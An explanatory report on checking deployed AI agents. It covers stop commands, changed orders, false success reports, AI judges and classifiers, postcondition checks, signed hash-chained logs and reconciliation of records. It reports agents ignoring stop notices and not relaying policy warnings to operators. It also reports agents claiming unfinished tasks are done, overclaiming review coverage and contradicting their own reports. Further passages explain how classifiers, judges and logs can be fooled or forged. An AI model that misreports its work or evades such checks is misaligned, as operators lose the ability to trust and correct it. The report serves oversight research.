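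Conflicting instructions also affected whether the agents withdrew. In a smaller test, the agents' initial instructions stated that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o went ahead despite the notice in four of five trials, while GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all five. GPT-4o's choice may well have been right for an authorised operator, but someone who knew only about the notice would have seen it ignore a command.

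Another version of the notice only informed agents of a policy and allowed them to continue. In 100 trials, no agent told its operator about the policy. Operators who rely on an agent to relay warnings from the systems it uses may never learn of those warnings.

The harness is more dependable than the model for stopping a running agent, but it can't undo a command that has already run or control a process that the agent has started elsewhere. Munirathinam's fallbacks for those cases are to kill the process, revoke the agent's credentials or cut its network connection. Yue killed the process, but had to go to another room to do it.

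Operators can test their stop command in advance by giving the agent a long, harmless task, sending the command from the device they would use in an emergency, and checking whether the agent stops issuing commands. A short task with a nearly empty context would not reproduce the conditions that caused Yue's trouble.

### How quickly agents absorb a changed order

Operators more often want to change an order than to cancel it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a test of how agents handle such changes. It uses 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a discussion forum and a map service. The user begins with a request that is incomplete, wrong or too detailed, and partway through the task sends a message that adds a requirement, corrects the request or withdraws part of it.

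To time the message, the team first let each agent carry out the original request and counted its actions. They then replayed the run and inserted the message 60% of the way through. The agent had to continue from there, with the website in whatever state its earlier actions had left it. The main measure is the share of tasks that satisfy the final request within k further actions:

SR(k) = (number of tasks with τ ≤ k) / (total number of tasks),

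where τ is the number of actions between the message and success. A task that never succeeds never counts.

For all six models and all three kinds of message, the success rate rose quickly over about the first ten actions after the change, then levelled off. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 had satisfied the final request in about 50% of tasks after ten actions and 55% after 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from roughly 40% to 44%, and the three open-weight models reached 23% to 30% after 30 actions.

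The ten actions include the remaining work on the task, so they don't measure how long a model takes to notice a new order. An agent may change course at once and still need eight clicks to finish. The levelling off is more informative, because agents in these tests that had not satisfied the new request after about ten actions rarely did so when given 20 more. An operator in that position would do better to step in than to keep waiting.

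Some of the failures may have come from tasks that were too hard for these models, all of which now have stronger successors, rather than from the interruption. The agents in the comparison runs never received the new message, so those runs don't show how often the agents would have succeeded with the complete request from the start. The comparison does show that the agents used the new information. Without the correction, most models almost never satisfied the corrected request, whereas Opus 4.5 satisfied it in more than half of the tasks after receiving the correction.

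The number of actions gives an operator little sign that an agent is having trouble with a change. When the message added a requirement, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model. But Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote about 44% more text, and several models wrote the most extra text in tasks they failed both with and without the message.

Zou and colleagues also divided the necessary information among up to three messages. The Claude models improved with each message, and Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 21% after one to 42% after three. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved with the second message, but its success rate fell from 21.2% to 20.6% with the third. That difference amounts to a single task, so it is weak evidence that successive changes can interfere with each other.

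An agent can accept a new instruction and still carry out the old one. In one failure, a user asked an agent to compare the walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University. After the agent had filled in a starting point and requested directions, the user added that the trip should start at Randyland, an art museum. A successful agent changed the starting point on the map, had the site recalculate the routes and reported the difference. The failing agent left the old starting point in the form and reported the times for the old route. It might have acknowledged the change, in which case only the map would have shown the user that the answer was for the wrong journey.

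## Checking an AI agent's report against what it did

People who delegate work to an agent often see only its final report. The most serious error in such a report is false success, the claim that an unfinished task is done.

### How often agents report false success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for false success in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a customer-service test. In each run, an agent dealt with a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. A program then compared the final database with the one a correct run would have produced.

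| Tasks | Runs | Failures | False success, as a share of failures | Admitted failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 4,029 | 895 | about 48% | 28% | 24% |
| Telephone company | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In the telephone tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer could also check the state. A customer who tries the phone and finds it still broken gives the agent independent feedback before the conversation ends. This probably explains part of the gap. Even if every unclear case were a false success, the share would reach only 21%. But Advani had only one set of such tasks, with 15 false successes, and treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

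The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In its false successes, that reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, rather than a check of whether it had.

Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set" marked a claim of completion, while phrases such as "I cannot" and "unable to process" marked an admission of failure. A failure counted as a false success if the message contained only completion phrases, and as unclear if it contained both kinds or neither. A manual check of 200 cases agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time.

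This rule doesn't test whether the agent took the action it reported. If an agent issues a refund that company policy forbids, the run fails because the database ends up in the wrong state, but the message "your refund has been processed" is still true. Some of the 616 false successes may therefore be accurate reports of actions the agent shouldn't have taken.

To avoid depending on wording, Advani turned to AppWorld, a test in which agents manage a user's email, payments and shopping. These agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome, so Advani left them out. The other two recorded a status for 1,879 failed runs, and in 75.8% of those runs the status was "success".

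In Advani's counts, a status of "success" was wrong in 1,425 of 2,014 runs, or about 71%, while all 454 reports of failure were right. The models tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, are all old by now, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

Newer models still misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review every file in a collection and report the scope of their review. All the files fitted in the models' context. A program counted a file as read if the output of the agent's tool calls contained even one line found only in that file.

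Even by this lenient standard, the agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed defects planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Agents' reports on real programming work can also be unreliable. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports with records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. This category is broader than false success because it includes claims that may be true but that the agent had no evidence for.

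In one case, a developer told an agent about errors caused by missing database tables. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist. They didn't, because the new routine discarded every instruction that began with a comment, and all the instructions did. The agent had edited the code, so a list of its edits would have supported its report. The developer discovered the problem by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

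### Which failures users notice

The developer in that case had an error message to go on. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft and Georgia Tech study, suggests that users consider the worst failures harder to spot.

The team collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities. A language model picked out 4,367 posts in which an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect. The team sorted the 6,623 failures in these posts into 23 categories, which they call the MANDATE taxonomy. The largest category was agents that kept running without making progress (15.4%), followed by ignored instructions (13.0%), departures from the expected course of the work (11.5%) and false accounts of what the agent had done (10.3%).

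Reddit posts show what people complain about, which may differ from what happens to them most. The team therefore asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios, each illustrating one category of failure, and to rate how serious the failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, users tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). The failures they rated both severe and hard to notice included giving false accounts of the agent's actions, bypassing security controls, and taking consequential steps without asking.

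These are the opinions of 14 to 17 people per category about written scenarios, and nobody measured how often users catch each failure. The correlation may also arise partly because people judge a failure to be more severe when it would go unseen.

Users who said they had experienced a failure rated it easier to notice than users who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. But users who didn't notice a failure when it happened will say they haven't experienced it. The 20,574-session study of coding agents also misses failures that users didn't notice.

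When asked what they would do about misreported work, users often said they would check it by hand. One participant described reading the changed lines of code before committing them, "rather than trusting the agent's summary". Such checks take some of the time that delegation was meant to save. In the sessions Yang and colleagues studied, resolving a false claim after a developer challenged it also took time, averaging another 4.3 messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time.

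### Asking another model whether the task is done

Companies with thousands of runs a day can't have people read them all, so many of them use an AI judge, a second language model that reads each run and decides whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five models as judges on tau2-bench, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

The score in this test, known as AUROC, is the probability that the judge finds a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The highest score was 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the actions a correct agent would take, didn't help.

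Advani attributes the judges' mistakes to confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs that ended in a claim of completion 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs that ended in an admission. But confident language can't fully explain the mistakes, because the best judge still scored just 0.605 when Advani removed everything the agents had written and left only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results.

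Judges did no better on AppWorld, where the highest score was 0.54, but that result is little evidence of how well they judge. The test asked them to tell false successes from admitted failures. The agent had failed in both cases, so a perfect judge would have called them all failures and scored about 0.5.

More recent judges have done much better with narrower questions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested agents on 12 office and customer-service tasks. For each task, the judge answered 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether any email disclosed an API key, by checking the agent's tool calls.

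In one run, an agent emailed a new employee and wrote that the staff handbook was attached. The judge marked the item as failed because the tool call contained no attachment. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 95.6% of the questions in the Korean runs they checked and 99.3% in the Singaporean ones. Agreement was high partly because the agents met most of the criteria, so a judge that always answered yes would often have been right.

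Yang and colleagues ran a more demanding test, because over a third of the reports they used contained a bad claim. Their detector uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each checkable claim in a report, search the record of the work for evidence and check whether the evidence supports it. It scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The same model scored about 80% when simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

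It isn't clear how much of the improvement over Advani's judges comes from newer models and how much from asking the easier question of whether a report matches its record. Either way, a judge that reads only the record will miss effects the record doesn't contain. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* gives an example.

In that 2026 paper, an agent sends a presentation to the mailing group its user named. The transcript looks like routine internal email, and a judge reading it finds nothing wrong. But the group includes an address outside the company, which is visible only in the group's membership list.

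### Flagging suspicious runs for review

Advani also trained simple classifiers, which count the words and word pairs in a run and learn which counts correlate with false success. On tasks absent from the training data, they scored 0.83 to 0.85, well above the judges. One of them took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

The most useful phrases included "has been", "successfully" and "refund of", which suggests a problem of circularity. Advani used a list of phrases to label false successes, so every false success contained a phrase from the list, while a real success might contain none. A classifier could therefore do well just by relearning the list. When Advani removed the 30 most useful features, the score fell only from 0.940 to 0.939. A classifier trained on whole runs scored 0.932, and 0.924 without the agent's last message.

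So the classifiers had learned more than the list, but they may not have learned anything about false claims. The score of 0.940 comes from an easier test, in which runs of the same task appeared in both the training and the test data, so a classifier could learn to recognise the tasks that agents often fail.

The AppWorld labels don't depend on wording, and a classifier given only the sequence of tool calls scored 0.95 there. But the runs in that test were all failures, so the classifier was separating claims of success from admissions of failure, which the status field already does. A more useful result than the score is that runs with a false claim often read data repeatedly without changing anything. For example, an agent asked to pay a friend can't have done so if it never made a call that sends money.

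Operators can use a classifier like this to choose which runs to review first. Among Advani's customer-service runs that were either real or false successes, about 7% were false, so 10,000 similar runs would contain about 700 false successes. The table shows roughly what an operator would find by reviewing the most suspicious runs.

| Runs flagged | False successes caught | False alarms | False successes missed |
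|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 360 | 140 | 340 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 200 |
| 2,000 | 620 | 1,380 | 80 |

Reviewing 1,000 runs at random would catch only about 70. But the figures in the table are too good for a classifier that scores 0.83, and they fit the easier test with repeated tasks. If the suspicion scores are normally distributed, flagging 1,000 runs on unfamiliar tasks would catch about 300.

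Advani reports that the best judge caught only 13% of false successes when it flagged a tenth of the runs. Comparing this figure with the classifier's is unfair to the judge, because nearly half the runs in the judge's sample were false successes. Even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of those runs could have caught only about 21% of the false successes. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a judge that scores 0.64 would catch about 140 of the 700 false successes, still fewer than half as many as the classifier.

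The classifiers lose much of their advantage when the subject changes. Trained on airline runs and tested on shop runs, or the reverse, they scored 0.66 to 0.69. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new subject, the simplest one's score rose to between 0.79 and 0.83. A classifier trained on 2024 models and an older version of the benchmark scored 0.73 on the newer runs.

Different wording can also defeat these classifiers. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the last message of 50 honest failures so that it confidently claimed success, and the classifier's verdict changed to false success in 10. Advani counts those 10 as errors, but flagging them was correct because the rewritten messages were false claims. The concern is that the classifier presumably missed most of the other 40.

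### Looking at the result itself

A postcondition check tests whether the requested result holds by inspecting the system's state instead of relying on the agent's report. Suppose a customer should get $50 back for an order. After the agent finishes, the harness queries the payment system for all refunds on that order and checks that there is exactly one, for $50.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes checks that return true, false or unknown. "Unknown" is necessary because some systems take a while to show a change. If a check returns "false" too early, the agent may repeat an action that already worked, such as issuing a refund. The check must only read data, so that the harness can safely repeat it until the answer is clear.

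A check can also test too little. If it tests only whether the order status is "refunded", it would pass even if the agent had refunded only $5. As with a spacecraft's telemetry, the state may also be right for a reason other than the agent's action. If a colleague had already refunded the customer, the check would pass although the agent had done nothing, unless the harness had also checked the state before the agent started.

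These checks are especially valuable when a reply gets lost. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) considers a request that takes effect on the server but whose response never arrives. The agent sees the same timeout it would see if the request had failed, so it cannot work out by reasoning alone whether a retry is needed or would repeat the action. It can check the state before retrying, or the server can recognise a repeated request and ignore it, as a spacecraft's receiver does with a repeated frame.

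Wang measured the effect of postcondition checks by running matched pairs. Both runs in a pair had the same task, model and starting state, and the same deliberately wrong tool response, such as a report of success for an action that had failed. Only one agent in each pair could use the check. Across 144 pairs, checks reduced the rate of wrong final claims by 27.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.1 to 37.5).

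| Model | Reduction in wrong final claims |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47.9 points |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 35.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 |

The check did not help GPT-5.6 Sol because the model was already cautious about what it reported and avoided these errors without the check. In a smaller test where the action had only partly succeeded, checks improved the accuracy of final claims by 51.9 points over 27 pairs. Wang planted a misleading response in every run, so the results measure how much a check helps when a tool's response is wrong, but not how often tools give wrong responses in practice.

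Code that reads the state also outperforms an AI judge that reads the transcript. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that operate ordinary software, coded checks agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 tasks, while an AI judge agreed with them on 95. A judge that sees part of a terminal window has to infer the rest, while a program can read the exact value.

Operators have to check an agent's report against evidence the agent didn't write. In a flight-booking run described by Baek and colleagues, the agent clicked the payment button, and the tool's response included an instruction to take a snapshot of the page to see what had changed. The agent didn't take one, but reported a message saying that payment was complete. The page still showed the payment form. The agent then claimed to see a confirmed reservation, added both flights to the user's calendar and announced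 that the booking was finished.

A user who checked the calendar would have found the flights there, but only the booking site's records could have shown that the reservation was unconfirmed. A second opinion adds no evidence if nobody has checked the booking. In another run, the agent admitted that it couldn't find the reservation details, and the language model playing the user invented them, including a confirmation number.

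### When there is nothing to check

Some tasks leave no result in any system the operator can read. If an agent sends an email, the operator can check the outbox, but usually can't see whether the message reached the recipient or ended up in a spam folder. If it files a form with another company, the operator may get only a reference number. Like the acknowledgements in aviation, the outbox entry and the reference number each confirm only one stage of the task.

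Reading is another example. The file reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied changed none of the files, so inspecting them could not show which ones an agent had opened. The only direct evidence was the record of the agent's tool calls. An operator who relies on such a record needs to know that nobody has altered it, which is the purpose of signed records.

Even when the state is readable, someone has to decide what would prove that the agent carried out the command. Wang notes that older systems often don't contain this information, so a developer or company policy has to supply it. The proof is fairly obvious for "refund $50", but two managers might disagree about whether the agent had done what "sort out this customer's complaint" asked for.

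A request can also be so vague that it has no end point. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Your Wish Is My Commit* using refactoring, which means tidying code without changing what it does. They gave coding agents 60 small Java programs that were already in good shape. A simulated developer then asked for more refactoring ten times in a row, without saying what to change or why.

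Standard measures of code quality improved mostly on the first request. The agents kept editing anyway, and left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. Each request was to refactor further, so an operator can't really call this disobedience. But the agents sometimes said no further change was needed and changed the code in the same turn.

On the 50 short algorithm programs, Jiang and colleagues reported that 36.0% of such "stopping" turns by Claude Sonnet 4.6 still contained edits, compared with 24.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, 16.0% for GPT-5.4, and 4.0% for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. On ten larger student projects, the figure for Opus 4.8 was 71.7%, more than twice that of any other model.

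These percentages are less certain than they look. Jiang and colleagues used a list of keywords to find the stopping statements, and about 28% of the turns it matched contained edits. They count these turns as the list's mistakes when measuring its precision, but as the agents' contradictions when measuring the agents. Some may be neither, since an agent that makes one small edit and says the rest of the code is already clean hasn't contradicted itself.

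The low figures for the GPT models also don't show that their statements about stopping were accurate. GPT-5.4 never left an algorithm program unchanged before the last of the ten turns, so almost any earlier statement that it was stopping must have come with an edit. Its 16.0% makes more sense as an average over programs, with a zero for each program in which it made no such statement.

A developer can test an agent's claim that nothing needed changing by comparing the files before and after the turn. Any difference shows that the agent kept editing. No program can decide whether the code is clean enough, because that depends on what the developer wants.

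## Verifiable execution logs for AI agents

When an agent's work leaves nothing else to inspect, as in the file reviews, the record of its tool calls is the main evidence of what it did. This record is usually an ordinary file that anyone with write access can change. This is a problem when a customer or auditor has to rely on a record kept by the company that runs the agent. A verifiable log lets an outsider check for later changes without trusting that company.

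### Four records in a chain

Verifiable logs depend on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program calculates from data. Changing even one character of the data produces a completely different hash. With SHA-256, the usual method, nobody knows a practical way to make two different pieces of data with the same hash.

The program that keeps the log describes an action in a record, adds the hash of the previous record, and signs both with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can create one. In symbols:

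s_k = Sign(a_k, h_{k−1}) and h_k = H(a_k, h_{k−1}, s_k).

Here a_k is the description of action k, s_k is the signature, and h_k is the hash of the finished record. A receipt is a signed record that a particular action was requested or performed.

Suppose an agent handles a refund in four steps:

| Record | Action | Link to the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up order 118 | None |
| 2 | Read the refund policy | h₁ |
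| 3 | Refunded $50 | h₂ |
| 4 | Emailed the customer | h₃ |

The company sends h₄ and the number of records to an outside auditor. If someone later tampers with the log, the auditor can make three checks:

| Change | Signatures | Links | Auditor's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the amount in record 3 | Record 3 fails | Record 4 no longer matches record 3 | Matches |
| Delete record 2 | All valid | Record 3 doesn't match record 1 | Wrong number of records |
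| Cut off record 4 | All valid | All match | Wrong hash and wrong number |
| Edit record 3, then sign records 3 and 4 again | All valid | All match | Wrong hash |

The signatures reveal the edit because they cover the amount. The deletion leaves three genuine records, so the signatures don't reveal it, but the gap breaks the chain. Cutting off the end leaves a shorter, valid chain, so only the auditor's copy can reveal the change. Only that copy can reveal the last change too, since the person making it has the private key.

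*Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) proposes a format that works this way. In its test, changing a user's name from "alice" to "mallory" in the first record makes that record's signature check fail and breaks the link at the second record.

The auditor needs to get the public key from somewhere other than the log. Otherwise someone could rewrite all four records, sign them with a new key and put the matching public key in each one. Every signature and link would then be valid. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, calls a signature checked with a key from the log itself "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance.

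The copy of the latest hash also has to be out of the company's reach. Farley points out that anyone who can delete the receipts can also delete a copy stored beside them. Similarly, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log, which accepts new entries but not changes, still requires trust in the company if the company runs it.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, lets operators store the latest hash in a locked storage area or a public log. Each stored hash protects only the records that existed when it was sent. If operators send one every hour, someone could still delete almost an hour of the most recent records without detection.

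Even with outside copies, a company could keep two different logs, each internally consistent, and show them to different auditors. The auditors would discover this only by comparing what they had received.

Long-lasting logs can also conflict with privacy. The *aiAuthZ* system erases the stored contents of old records but keeps their hashes, so an auditor can still check the chain. However, a hash doesn't always hide the original value. If a record contains only the hash of a refund amount, anyone can find the amount by hashing every likely value until one matches.

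### What the 2026 proposals record

Several developers published formats for agent receipts in 2026. Three of these formats are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author replaces it.

Farley's draft is known as Acta, and Sahu's format as Agent Action Receipts. The third draft is xkumakichi's *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (2026). In summer 2026 the IETF's index listed Acta and XAIP Receipts as individual drafts with no assigned route to publication. Agent Action Receipts is also an individual draft. None of the three had expired by 5 December 2026. XAIP Receipts expires on 3 January 2027, Agent Action Receipts on 17 February and Acta on 2 March. All three have working software, but none is an adopted standard.

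A fourth proposal, Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, is a research paper from the company AlphaBitCore with a prototype.

| Proposal | Who signs | What it records | What a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acta | Software that decides whether the agent may use a tool | The tool, the decision and the time, with an optional link to the previous record | Whether this software issued the decision, and under which published policy |
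| XAIP | The agent, and optionally the party that gave it the task | The tool, hashes of the input and output, the duration, and success or failure | Whether the signers signed the same record, and whether a known input matches it |
| Agent Action Receipts | Control software running beside the agent | The kind of action, its details, the time, and success or failure, with a required link | Whether anyone without the key has changed, removed or reordered earlier records |
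| Proof of Execution | A gateway that permits actions, and a separate recorder | Permissions, effects and the inputs needed to replay the run | Whether each recorded effect had permission, and whether the history is intact |

An Acta receipt for the refund could show that the agent was allowed to use the refund tool, but not that the tool ran. Farley warns against confusing the two and calls for a second receipt after the action. To protect private data, Acta also forbids putting a tool's raw arguments in a receipt, so the receipt wouldn't show whether the refund was for $50 or $500. It may instead carry a hash of the request, which an auditor who has the original request can check.

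XAIP doesn't link its records, so a verifier can check each receipt on its own but can't tell from the receipts whether any are missing. XAIP and Agent Action Receipts both include a field for success, but the value is only what the signer reported. The time comes from the signer's clock too, unless an outside timestamping service also signs the hash.

Proof of Execution checks five conditions. The run must start with valid permission. Every action with an effect must have its own permission from the gateway, within the allowed scope. Nothing may change after the gateway refuses an action. The chain must be intact. The recorded inputs and software versions must match their hashes so that someone can replay the run.

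In Rhodes and Kang's tests on one computer, recording and checking added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. This lengthened a minimal task from 4.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, but added only 4.4% to the running time of a batch of 50 parallel tasks. A typical record of eight events took up 1.1 kilobytes after compression. Saving the documents and tool outputs needed for a replay could make the record ten to a hundred times larger.

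In 10,000 trials of each kind of attack, the prototype rejected every altered record and every action that skipped the gateway. Rhodes and Kang say this confirms that the mechanism works but does not show that the system is secure. The checks look for exactly the faults that the researchers introduced, so they would miss an action that never enters the record.

To prevent that, Rhodes and Kang give only one component the credentials needed to make changes, and that component must get a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before each change. If the agent can't get credentials any other way, it can't make a change without leaving a record. But the record comes first, so a crash just after the acknowledgement could leave a record of a refund that never went through.

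### A second signature from the caller

XAIP lets the caller, the party that gave the agent its task, sign the same record as the agent. The agent's software sends the record to the caller, which checks it and returns a signature without revealing its private key.

This can expose a changed instruction. Suppose the caller asked for a $50 refund and the agent's record contains the hash of a request for $500. The caller can hash its original request, see that the hashes differ and refuse to sign. But an agent could record the correct hash and send a different request to the payment company, and the caller's check would not detect this.

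The draft says the second signature shows that the caller accepted the record as describing a task it had assigned, but not that the caller saw the result. If one company controls both keys, the signatures don't come from independent observers. The parties could also agree to sign a false record. A caller that signs automatically adds no check, like a pilot who sends WILCO without reading the instruction.

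The service that receives the request could sign instead. A payment company's signed receipt for $50 would be much better evidence of the refund than the caller's signature, because the company handled the money. But this works only with services that agree to issue receipts.

### Proving which model ran

An agent's log may name the model that produced each step, but operators have to trust that whoever wrote the log named the right one. The statistical audits described earlier can't show which model handled a particular request.

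Some processors, known as trusted hardware, can run a program in an isolated area that even the computer's owner can't read or change. The processor hashes the program it loaded and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. If that program also hashes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), a customer can compare that hash with the one the provider published. The customer still has to trust the manufacturer and the isolation.

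*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports that this protection added less than 10% performance overhead to most typical language-model requests on graphics processors.

A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then computes a proof that those weights produced the output from the given input. These proofs require much more computation. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, a pass that normally takes less than a second. At that speed, proving 100 passes would take about a day.

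Both measurements are from 2024, so the overhead is probably lower now. The gap is large enough that trusted hardware is likely to remain the practical choice for agents, which call a model many times in one task.

Both methods link an answer to a particular set of weights. If the weights are secret, the customer has to trust the provider's claim that they belong to the advertised model, but can still detect a later switch. Rhodes and Kang point out that a program in a protected area can still take unauthorised actions.

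### Records that are false from the start

A signature shows who signed a record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by modifying the harness of aider, a coding agent, to write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The harness sealed each record with a hash chain, which passed its check in all 28 runs.

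Gaps can also appear without any intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model's reply contains more than one, the harness rejects it and prompts the model to send only one, but saves neither the rejected reply nor the prompt. In one set of 28 runs, rejected replies left gaps in 19 of the records, though each of those 19 looked complete.

Careful reading didn't reliably reveal tampering either. Dai and colleagues gave three language models and 20 people a mix of unaltered records and records with one subtle change. One model identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered ones. Another identified 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. The people, whose verdicts the researchers combined in groups of three, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

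Dai and colleagues then added a second record that the harness couldn't write to. One part logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, and another logged the programs that ran and the files that changed. A program compared the two records. Anything found only in the second record had been left out of the harness's record, and anything found only in the harness's record had been invented or altered.

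This method detected all 28 false records that had passed the hash check. In a stricter test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before any runs. The program caught 64 of 66 alterations and found no invented text in the 84 unaltered records. On another set, it caught 109 of 115 but wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Further exceptions reduced the false alarms to one, but the researchers wrote some of those exceptions after seeing the records.

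The two parts of the outside record detect different kinds of falsification. In 14 runs, the researchers set up a harness to change the output of failed software tests to a pass before the model saw it. The harness recorded the same false output that the model received, so comparing messages did not reveal the change. The test program's own exit code still showed a failure in all 11 runs in which a test had failed.

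Dai and colleagues tested only five harnesses, on tasks of up to seven minutes, and assumed that whoever kept the outside record was honest. They checked part of that assumption by comparing the outside record with the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and the two matched exactly. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

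### Recording the command as well as the action

Operators can't detect an ignored command from a list of actions alone, even if the list is complete and accurate. If an agent ignores a command to issue a refund, the list looks the same as if nobody had asked for one. The log therefore has to include each command, with an identifier and a deadline.

Suppose the operator's system records command 7, "refund $50 on order 118 by 14:00", and passes it to the harness. The harness attaches the number 7 to every resulting action.

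| What the log contains | What the operator can conclude |
|---|---|
| Command 7 and no refund by 14:00 | The agent has ignored the command or is late |
| Command 7 and a $50 refund at 14:20 | The agent carried out the command late |
| Command 7 and $50 in store credit | The agent replaced the command with something else |
| A refund with no command number | The agent acted without a recorded command |

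A program can check for the first case as soon as the deadline passes, as a discrepancy alarm does in a factory. It should allow for commands that the operator has cancelled or replaced. The operator still needs a postcondition check to confirm the refund itself.

The command record should come from outside the harness, because a harness that loses a message might also lose the record of it. In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, Nelson (2026) proposes that before the agent acts, the user sign a hash of the instructions, the limits of the task and a time window. An append-only log would then store the signed order. The May 2026 version of the draft expired on 4 November.

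The harness, not the model, should assign the command number to each action. Acta has a similar field for grouping the steps of a task, and Farley warns that an agent could fill it with misleading values. A signature would protect those values from later changes but would not make them correct.

It also helps to record when the harness gives each message to the model. In Summer Yue's case, the screenshots couldn't show whether OpenClaw had held back her orders to stop or the model had read them and carried on. A log of delivery times would have shown which. Such a log is like the staged acknowledgements used for spacecraft, but it ends at delivery because nobody can record when a model "accepts" an instruction.

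Some commands have no deadline because they forbid something, so they need a different check. For "Don't delete anything until I approve," an earlier approval must cover every deletion, and the agent's own note that the user approved isn't enough to prove it.

### Comparing the log with someone else's records

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) uses an invented company to show how to check such approvals. The company states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The paper turns this into a narrower rule that before the agent sends an email with an attachment, a person must have approved both the recipient and the exact file.

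Three separate systems keep records. The agent logs what it sent, an authorisation server logs what people approved, and a mail gateway logs what left the company.

| Email | What the records show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | Approval at 10:02:11 and delivery at 10:02:15, with the same recipient and file in all three records | Followed the rule |
| Second | A confirmation in the agent's chat window, but no approval on the server | Broke the rule |
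| Third | No approval in the agent's log, and the server's log for that hour is missing | Undecidable |
| Fourth | Delivery at the gateway, but no entry in the agent's signed log | Undecidable |

A valid signature doesn't prove that a log is complete. Suppose an agent's signed log passes every check but contains three emails, while the email gateway recorded four. The agent may have sent the extra email, or a person may have sent it from the same account. To settle this, the gateway would have to record which program sent each email.

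One confirmed violation is enough to disprove the company's statement, but to prove it, the auditor has to account for every email. Zhao and colleagues argue that the agent's log alone can never prove it. The log would look the same if the agent sent only approved emails or if it also sent an unapproved one and left it out of the log. An auditor who reads only that log must reach the same conclusion in both cases, so concluding that every email had approval would be wrong in the second.

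Reconciliation means comparing separately kept records, and it should check each record for entries missing from the other. For the refund, the company would compare its agent's log with the payment company's list. A refund that appears only in the agent's log probably never went through. If a refund appears only in the payment company's list, either the agent issued it without logging it or someone else issued it. Using the same identifier for each request in both records makes matching much easier, especially if the agent issues several $50 refunds on the same day.

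Reconciliation covers only the routes that the other party can see. If an agent can bypass the company's email gateway by sending messages through a public website, the gateway's log won't include them. The second record also has to be independent in practice, because a gateway log adds little if the team responsible for the agent can edit it.

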